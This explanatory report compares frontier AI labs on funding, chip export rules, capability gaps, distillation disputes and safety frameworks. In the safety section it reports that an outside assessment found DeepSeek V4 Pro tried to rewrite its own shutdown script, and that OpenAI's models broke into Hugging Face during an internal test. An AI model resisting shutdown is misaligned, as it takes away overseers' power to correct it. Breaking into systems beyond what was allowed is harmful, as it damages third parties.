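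A former Google executive told *The Guardian* that commercial work increasingly dominated Google DeepMind, according to InternetUA's *Деміс Гассабіс передає оперативне керівництво Google DeepMind* (2026). Google denied that Hassabis's handover of operational leadership was related to Gemini's performance and said he had been considering it for a long time. Both accounts could be true, since Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, partly because Google was trying to improve the model's programming ability, and Hassabis had reason to prefer science to managing product competition.

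Alphabet doesn't publish a budget for Google DeepMind. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, about eight times OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2026, so the lab is unlikely to run out of money while Pichai thinks it matters. He can also overrule its research agenda more easily than anyone outside DeepSeek can overrule Liang's. Google keeps Gemini closed but publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, which people have downloaded more than 900 million times.

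### Safe Superintelligence: no products at all

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They planned to build a safe superintelligence, an AI that can do everything people can do and doesn't endanger them. They would release nothing before then, so that customers' demands couldn't divert the research. Gross left in June 2025, and Sutskever became chief executive.

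The plan also reflects Sutskever's view that larger models and more data bring diminishing returns, and that today's models generalise badly, excelling at a task but failing when the setting changes. According to 余, he wants a method of learning closer to the brain's. Models from the labs that sell products have kept improving quickly since he founded SSI, which is evidence against a general slowdown, though his narrower complaint about generalisation could still be right.

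SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees and a valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation from investors including Alphabet and Nvidia. The data company PitchBook puts the total raised before July 2026 at $7 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). SSI therefore apparently raised about $4 billion without announcing it. It had no revenue, and only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

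In 2023 Liang found that venture capitalists wouldn't fund a lab that put research first, but a year later American investors gave SSI a billion dollars on even less commercial terms. Sutskever had helped invent the technology behind modern AI, while few people outside China had heard of Liang, a fund manager.

In July 2026 Nvidia invested a large sum in SSI, reportedly $5 billion. SSI expects the deal to give it ten times as much compute within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia's staff saw some of SSI's secret research before they agreed, which suggests that the lab has made progress. But Nvidia had another reason to invest, because it could win a famous customer from Google, whose chips SSI had mainly used until then. If the $5 billion figure is correct and the investment is in cash, SSI has raised about $12 billion. Even if SSI had no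 customers, that would pay for more than four years of infrastructure at DeepSeek's 2026 rate of spending.

By late August SSI was close to giving up part of its plan. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might soon present its first product. Globes' Hebrew article describes the product as an attempt to overcome the memory limits of current models and let them adapt to a user in real time. That sounds close to continual learning, which Liang considers the next great obstacle, though a model can remember a user's preferences without learning to do a job. A launch would not necessarily mean that SSI needs income, since Sutskever may want to learn from users, as OpenAI said it did.

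SSI hasn't made public how its votes are divided. Sutskever runs the company and its reputation depends heavily on him, so investors could hardly replace him without destroying much of their investment's value. Nvidia can still influence him, because SSI will need Nvidia's chips for its larger experiments. SSI has so far released no models and shared almost nothing it has learned.

### Do products pay for AGI research?

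In the table, each lab's estimated cost is its revenue plus its loss, except for OpenAI's 2025 figure, which is its reported spending. The DeepSeek and Zhipu figures use net losses, which can include items unrelated to operations.

| Lab and period | Revenue, $ billion | Costs, $ billion | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13 | 34 | 38% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10 | 23.5 | 43% |
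| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 96% |
| DeepSeek, January to July 2026 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 40% |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 32% |

Anthropic is the best evidence that products can pay for frontier research. In one year, its customers went from covering about a third of its costs to covering nearly all of them, even though its spending rose fivefold. But the costs in the table don't yet include most of the compute it has promised to buy.

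OpenAI's record is much weaker. At its early 2026 gross margin of 39%, $10 billion of revenue would leave $3.9 billion for research and other costs after paying to serve users. That is a little over a fifth of those costs in the third quarter. Investors paid for most of the rest. Customers covered almost the same share of accounting costs at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, even though Liang treats sales as a by-product. But DeepSeek's cash spending on servers was far higher than the costs in its accounts.

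Products also help indirectly, because revenue persuades investors to put in more. SSI has raised several billion dollars without a product, but nobody has raised a hundred billion that way. Before its listing, Anthropic had raised about twenty times as much as SSI had before the Nvidia deal. How much a lab needs products therefore depends on how much compute AGI will take. A small group of patient investors may be enough if AGI takes a new idea and a moderate number of chips, as Sutskever seems to believe. If it takes the $750 billion or $800 billion of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy, only a lab with a huge business, or a parent that has one, can pay for it.

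Liang expects to need both a new idea for continual learning and more chips than DeepSeek's first funding round could buy.

### Do products get in the way?

Critics of products cite Google DeepMind most often as an example. The lab won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and 新智元 reports that Google has since moved AlphaFold researchers to Gemini. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start a company that aims to automate research. He said working outside a public company allows decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest.

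Google may have given up valuable science by moving people from AlphaFold to Gemini, but this isn't clearly a move away from AGI. AlphaFold does one scientific job extremely well, whereas Gemini is a general model, and making it better at programming and reasoning is what most labs mean by working towards AGI. Some of the researchers who left Google can't have been trying to escape products, because they went to companies with more commercial pressure. Noam Shazeer joined OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic.

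Selling coding tools diverts a lab from AGI research the least, because its own researchers use the tools every day. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Zhipu all treat programming as both a business and a step towards AGI. Advertising diverts a lab the most, because engineers who build a system for selling adverts bring in money but don't make a model more intelligent. OpenAI sells both coding tools and adverts, so its revenue figures alone don't show how much of its effort goes into AGI.

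Serving customers also uses chips that researchers want. An American lab that earns more can usually buy or rent more chips, so a popular product can eventually increase the compute available for research. Even with more money, a Chinese lab can't get the best chips as easily, and both Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team have run short of chips while serving customers. The claim that products distract from research is therefore stronger in China than in the United States, and Liang's neglect of his chatbot makes more sense there.

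The research that product companies never try is harder to measure. Customers will pay for a slightly better coding agent right away, but not for five years of work on a new way of learning that may fail. SSI exists to do that kind of work. If it solved continual learning with a few dozen people, the case for working without products would be much stronger. So far it has released too little for outsiders to judge whether it is making progress.

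### Do American labs pursue AGI while Chinese labs build applications?

The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all name AGI as their goal, which doesn't fit the common contrast between American labs that race to AGI and Chinese labs that care about practical uses. The labs' products don't fit it well either. OpenAI sells adverts and subscriptions to a mass audience, while DeepSeek has let its chatbot stagnate and refuses to make videos. Zhipu spent more than twice its revenue on research in the first half of 2026. Of the seven labs compared here, the two with the largest businesses are both American.

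The contrast fits China's big technology companies better. ByteDance and Alibaba compete for hundreds of millions of chatbot users, and the needs of Alibaba's cloud customers determine much of what the Qwen team works on. But Google similarly puts Gemini into its own products, so the contrast is partly between start-ups and large companies.

The evidence is stronger for a difference in how much labs put into risky, long-term research, which Yao Shunyu and Lin Junyang both described at the Beijing summit. Investors also differed, at least at first. American investors funded SSI when it had ten employees and no intention of selling anything, while DeepSeek had to rely on a hedge fund until 2026. That year, investors put about $20 billion into DeepSeek and mostly gave up their votes, but no unknown Chinese research lab has yet raised money on such terms.

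## Chips, distillation and the gap with US labs

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu raised billions of dollars in 2026, but US export rules limit which chips they can buy with the money. In November the United States also restricted the computing power they can rent abroad. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were making it harder for other labs to train on their models' answers, a technique called distillation.

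### The export rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has extended the rules several times. It relaxed one rule in January 2026 and now considers requests to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough of the chips, have them tested there and check who will use them. The change doesn't cover Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips, such as the B300.

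BIS tightened the rules again on 31 May, telling exporters that companies headquartered in China need a licence for controlled chips wherever they operate, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Data centres that might already have received such chips without a licence could keep using them for now.

The rule in force since 19 November covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres outside China. According to BIS (2026), its purpose is to prevent remote computing from undermining the limits on physical exports. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

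Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, whether in a single data centre or across several that share work over a network. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which rates it at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same rating as H100s, for a total of nearly three times the threshold.

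Data centres that already provide more than this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is an American company. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the details.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). K3 came out in July 2026, so the next major model would normally follow around January 2027. With a twelve-month interval, it would come out in July 2027, after the company's planned stock-market listing.

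The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship model has stalled and that Zhipu has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of the newspaper's sources blamed Zhipu's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and thought the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

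### How much compute the labs have

In the leaked transcript of the May meeting, Liang said DeepSeek had roughly 20,000 "H-class equivalents", meaning as much computing power as 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100. If that is right, Dylan Patel's early 2025 guess of more than 50,000 was probably too high, and a chip shortage becomes a better explanation for why DeepSeek neglected its chatbot that year.

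Huawei had also allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, according to ChinaTalk's account of the transcript. By Huawei's published specifications, an Ascend 950 runs the 8-bit calculations common in AI about half as fast as an H100, so the allocation would add the equivalent of about 8,000 H100s at best.

American clusters are much larger. By mid-2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus cluster in Memphis, ten times the figure for DeepSeek a year later. Amazon opened Project Rainier for Anthropic in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, though each is slower than an H100. Both labs also had access to other clusters.

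The difference also appears in the compute used to train individual models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates this compute from what is known about each model's size, training data and hardware. The table gives the estimates in units of 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

| Model | Released | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 |
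| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 |

Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but the overall difference is too large to be explained by an error in one estimate. Around the start of 2026, all three Chinese labs were releasing models trained with less than a third of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier. Those models were still far better than GPT-4, because researchers had learned to train better models with the same amount of compute. Kimi K3 is much larger than K2.5 and probably narrowed the difference in compute.

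### Huawei's chips and software

Replacing Nvidia's chips also means replacing CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on them. CUDA comes with many finely tuned routines for the operations that AI models need, and most AI researchers have written their programs for it. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make its equivalent, CANN, open source so that outside engineers could fix and improve it.

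A chip with a high rated speed can still run a model slowly if its software doesn't suit that model, as happened when DeepSeek's V4 first ran on AMD's chips. Huawei's engineers have to adapt their software whenever a lab changes its model's design, and DeepSeek changes its designs often.

Zhipu already serves some customers on Chinese chips, but its engineers first had to rewrite the software to work with the chips' limited, slow memory. Such changes can reduce how much memory a model needs but can't make the memory faster.

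Training a model is harder than serving it to customers, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a single faulty chip or connection can interrupt it. A lab can answer a customer's request with one server or a small group of them. Liang's investors asked more questions about training on Huawei's chips than about anything else. He was cautiously optimistic but gave few specifics.

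Huawei's chip supply is also limited. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei sold more chips to larger internet companies than it allocated to DeepSeek. Liang said those companies needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He presented DeepSeek's spending on Huawei mainly as support for a Chinese chip industry. DeepSeek was therefore not relying on Huawei in May, though tighter US rules could force it to.

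### How far behind the models are

According to the transcript, Liang's target was to cut DeepSeek's lag behind the best American models to six months and then to three. Whether a lab has met such a target depends partly on how one measures the lag.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To find the gap on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and works out how long ago the leading American model last had that score or a lower one. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

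Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The leading American models had scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5. K2.6 was therefore about five months behind.

The estimated gap depends heavily on how it is measured. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9 in Epoch AI's data, almost the same as the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier, on 7 August 2025. Epoch AI's method gives a gap of less than five months, because no American model clearly beat GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro. Eight months is a better estimate of how long Zhipu took to catch up with GPT-5, while Epoch AI's figure measures how long American labs had been clearly ahead of GLM-5.1's level.

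From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap between Chinese and American models averaged seven months by Epoch AI's method and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, eight points would take nearly seven months, so the gap looks larger when measured by scores than by the four-month figure.

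The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, found a larger gap using its own set of benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model, which CAISI tested in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. By that measure, DeepSeek had not yet reached even Liang's six-month target.

Moonshot came closer with K3 in July. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But a lab can choose benchmarks that suit its model. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, partly by having it turn known software flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well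 behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 could therefore be close to the frontier in ordinary programming but far behind it in cyberattacks, a harder and more specialised skill.

K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days on one index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That would meet Liang's three-month target if the American model was the best of its time. On another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Zhipu says GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion, but models of that size are not necessarily the best available.

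Evidence from 2026 suggests that the three labs are roughly three to eight months behind US labs, depending on the model, the skill tested and the method used. These comparisons use only released models. OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model in July, so the gap between the labs' internal models is probably larger.

### The distillation dispute

The dispute over distillation is about labs that use a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid. Distilling from a lab's own models, as DeepSeek did for V3, is uncontroversial.

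OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025, soon after R1 came out, and repeated the accusation to a committee of the US Congress in February 2026. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to prompt Claude over 16 million times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

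In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had carried out nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude from 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of passing Chinese users' data to Claude during distillation.

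While *Nature* was reviewing its paper, DeepSeek denied the charge about R1, telling the reviewers that the model had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model may have contained text those models wrote. China's Commerce Ministry said the American government's charge of "industrial-scale" distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

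Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and outsiders can't check its counts. Even if the counts are right, the exchanges can't account for most of the Chinese models' knowledge. A model gets most of its general knowledge and command of language from its main training, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for that stage of V3. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of that amount.

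The exchanges could matter far more in the final stage, when a lab teaches a model to reason, write code or use tools from a much smaller set of good examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to tune R1. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges would be about four times that number, while DeepSeek's 150,000 would be less than a fifth of it. Distillation would also save labs from paying experts to write examples. According to The Low Down's translation, Liang told investors in May that good labelled data was the main gap between Chinese and American labs. He said Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about half a year and could largely close the gap within another year. He also said time limited the work more than money or chips did.

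Claude's answers don't reveal the model's design, so Moonshot and DeepSeek couldn't have used them to copy Kimi Delta Attention or DeepSeek's memory-saving method, respectively. R1-Zero, the early version of R1, learned to reason without worked examples.

The delay of GLM-5.5 is better evidence that distillation matters than Anthropic's counts are. If stronger safeguards did contribute to the delay, Zhipu must have been relying on other labs' outputs for part of its training, even though Anthropic's February and June accusations didn't name the company. But the claim about safeguards depends on one unnamed source, and the delay could have other causes. 2027 will provide a clearer test. If the Chinese labs keep pace without access to American models' answers, distillation probably saved them time and money but gave them little they couldn't have developed themselves.

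### Does scarcity help or only slow them down?

Scarcity has pushed the Chinese labs towards efficiency. Liang told investors that Chinese labs have a structural cost advantage because American labs don't have to save money and so never learn to do it well. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's work on memory and long texts fits this push for efficiency, as does Zhipu's effort to get more from a 750-billion-parameter model.

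But efficiency can't make up for a shortage of chips indefinitely. The Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so an American lab can adopt the best ones and run them on ten times as many chips. China also spreads its limited supply across many companies. Liang complained that they were all doing the same work, whereas in the United States three labs had most of the resources.

The link between chip scarcity and open release is weaker. Competition and the wish to attract researchers explain open release better. A lab with too few chips to serve everyone does lose less by letting other companies host its models, and it gains users it couldn't have served. But Liang argued for openness in 2023, when High-Flyer had more chips than most Chinese companies, and Alibaba offered its large Qwen3-Max only through an API despite facing the same export rules.

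Scarcity slows the labs down. If a lab releases a major model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average, and if it releases one every twelve months, the average is six. Such a slowdown would widen Moonshot's gap by about three months on average, and by up to six just before a release, even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce the effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months, which is plausible by this arithmetic.

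The gap didn't widen between 2023 and early 2026 despite the export controls. This is weak evidence that controls don't work, because Chinese labs could still use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres and had easier access to American models' answers. They now risk losing both at about the same time, so their past success at keeping up is a poor guide to 2027. Liang could reach his three-month target only if DeepSeek's efficiency gains outweighed both any loss of compute and the progress of American labs, which are also using AI to speed up their research.

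## What the three labs have promised and published on safety

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its frontier safety framework. Such a framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Zhipu had no framework when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, last checked in June, and Moonshot doesn't appear to have one either. These frameworks matter more for labs that release open-weight models, because a lab can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

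| | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Signed | Not among the first 17 signatories | Signed |
| Frontier safety framework | Summary published in December 2026 | None known | None by June 2026 |
| Recent precaution with one model | Paid for an outside risk assessment of V4 Pro | Removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training | Held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks |

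### The promises of 2024

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 organisations that signed up at the Seoul AI summit. The organisers had approached others, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, commits each signatory to deciding in advance what level of risk from a model would be intolerable. The signatory must check how close its models come to that level and explain how it will keep them below it. If it can't keep a model below that level, it must not develop or release it. Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu had still not published one at the June check, almost 16 months after the deadline. It faced no penalty because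 the commitments are voluntary.

The Chinese commitments require less. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies promise to put someone in charge of AI safety and to have specialists test models before each release or update by trying to make them misbehave. They also promise to protect their data and infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and can't do, and study the risks of new technology such as agents. For open models, they promise only "appropriate safety measures". The text doesn't oblige a company to stop at any level of risk. DeepSeek appears in the English list of signatories as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name.

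Singer suggests the government didn't want to appear to be overregulating AI. But the state think tank behind the commitments, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), belongs to the industry ministry, and an earlier pledge from the same alliance foreshadowed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore have some reason to take the weaker text seriously.

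### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

DeepSeek's framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns it to one of three levels, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

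| Level | The new model's ability | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the normal safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models that labs offer only through their own services | Extra analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards and approval from an ethics committee |
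| L3 | At least equal to the best of those models | Evidence that the remaining risk is well below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

The red lines are levels of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. It took the risk categories from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek decides separately whether to put a model online and whether to publish its weights, so it could offer a model through its API and keep the weights closed. Before publishing any model's weights, it tests the model without the filters that protect its own service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters.

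Comparing new models with existing ones is reasonable, because a new hacking model adds little danger if anyone can already download a better one. But this makes a model's risk level depend on what other labs release. If DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model, that model is at L2. If Moonshot releases a better open-weight model the next day, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and no longer needs the extra analysis, although it is as dangerous as before.

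Few of DeepSeek's models are likely to reach L3 soon, because the company is still months behind the best American labs. If it caught up, as Liang wants, the strictest conditions would begin to matter.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. They all work for a company that Liang controls. The committee can invite outside experts, but outsiders have no power to block a release in any published account of the policy. Liu doubts that AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with business.

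DeepSeek has let outsiders test at least one model. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which came out a week before the policy. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek did not review the findings and could not veto them. Concordia AI also helped write the red lines, and the two roles give one organisation a lot of influence. It still published the embarrassing finding that the model had tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down.

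### A two-week delay and a filter

Zhipu announced on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

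In the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu describes this ability as "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on hacking exercises. Zhipu must therefore have expected the model to improve, though the speed may have surprised it.

The delay gave vetted security partners time to test the model and defenders time to fix their software. Zhipu also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, then released the weights under the MIT licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws, with no end date for the restriction, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Once its weights are public, Zhipu can't restrict access this way, and an attacker can run the model privately and train it to stop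 refusing harmful requests.

Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. An attacker would find it harder to restore knowledge the model never learned than to remove a filter. InternetUA reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these changes. The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

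Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. But neither Moonshot nor Zhipu has published a framework, so neither has committed to a particular test or limit for its next model.

### What the Western labs publish

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None is from a Chinese company. Most include capability levels that would require new precautions, security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, and limits on how people may use the model.

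OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers nearly the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy, with radiological and nuclear weapons added. OpenAI wrote it partly to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the same four headings as OpenAI's framework, so DeepSeek may also have had European regulators in mind.

These frameworks are longer than anything the Chinese labs have published, but they have serious gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The companies' plans for a model that escapes human control mostly described research still to be done.

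Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, much as DeepSeek's levels depend on what competitors have released.

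OpenAI's worst known failure, in which its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, began in an internal test. Rules about publishing weights can't prevent an accident like that. The index's reviewers want OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, instead of afterwards. DeepSeek needs such a check too, because Liang wants its next model to serve the company's own researchers first. DeepSeek says its policy covers a model's whole life cycle, but all the reported approvals concern releases.

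The Western labs also let more outsiders examine their work. According to the index, OpenAI uses a range of external testers and Anthropic has committed to third-party audits. Both have also recently delayed training for safety. Liu reports that OpenAI paused training internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. A two-month delay before training sets a lab back much more than Zhipu's two weeks.

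### How the AI Safety Index grades them

The July 2026 edition of the index covers nine companies, not including Moonshot, and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best, based on public documents, news reports, test results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

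| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D | D- |
| **Overall** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D-** | **F** |

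Zhipu and DeepSeek both received a D in the previous edition. Two Western companies, xAI of the United States and Mistral of France, also failed this time.

One objection to the index is that it rewards companies for publishing the documents that Western regulators and campaigners ask for. Some indicators depend on whether a company reports to a G7 programme, follows the EU's code of practice or answers the Future of Life Institute's own questionnaire. China isn't in the G7 or the EU. Chinese labs also deal with regulators in ways the public can't see. CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 but anonymised most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety.

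The grades partly support this objection. Zhipu comes closest to the leaders on current harms, the area that depends most on how models behave in tests. It is only one step below OpenAI there, but far behind on governance and information sharing. The objection is weaker for DeepSeek, because it got a D- on current harms too and, unlike Zhipu, didn't return the questionnaire.

The institute also tried to correct for the bias. It gave the seven reviewers an explanation of Chinese law for each area, and one of them, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. It concluded that the ratings of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than what the companies do voluntarily. If so, the grades might have been lower had the reviewers not taken that regulation into account.

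The American labs also do better in Concordia AI's own tests, which don't depend on what labs disclose. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reported that the risk scores of the GPT and Claude models had stayed low in every area tested, while those of DeepSeek's models had risen sharply before some of them fell. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that protection against misuse was improving across the industry but that safety against loss of control had stalled, according to the headlines in its *AI Safety in China*.

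The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect Zhipu's delay or DeepSeek's policy. Even if the policy earned DeepSeek a C for safety frameworks, the same grade as Google DeepMind, DeepSeek's overall score would rise from 0.47 to no more than about 0.8 out of 4.3, which is a D-.

### Does a lab without consumer products have fewer duties?

China has no general AI law. Its main binding rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. These companies must protect users' data and prevent illegal content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without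 offering it to the public. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, describes Chinese AI regulation as strict but aimed mainly at protecting the Communist Party's control of information.

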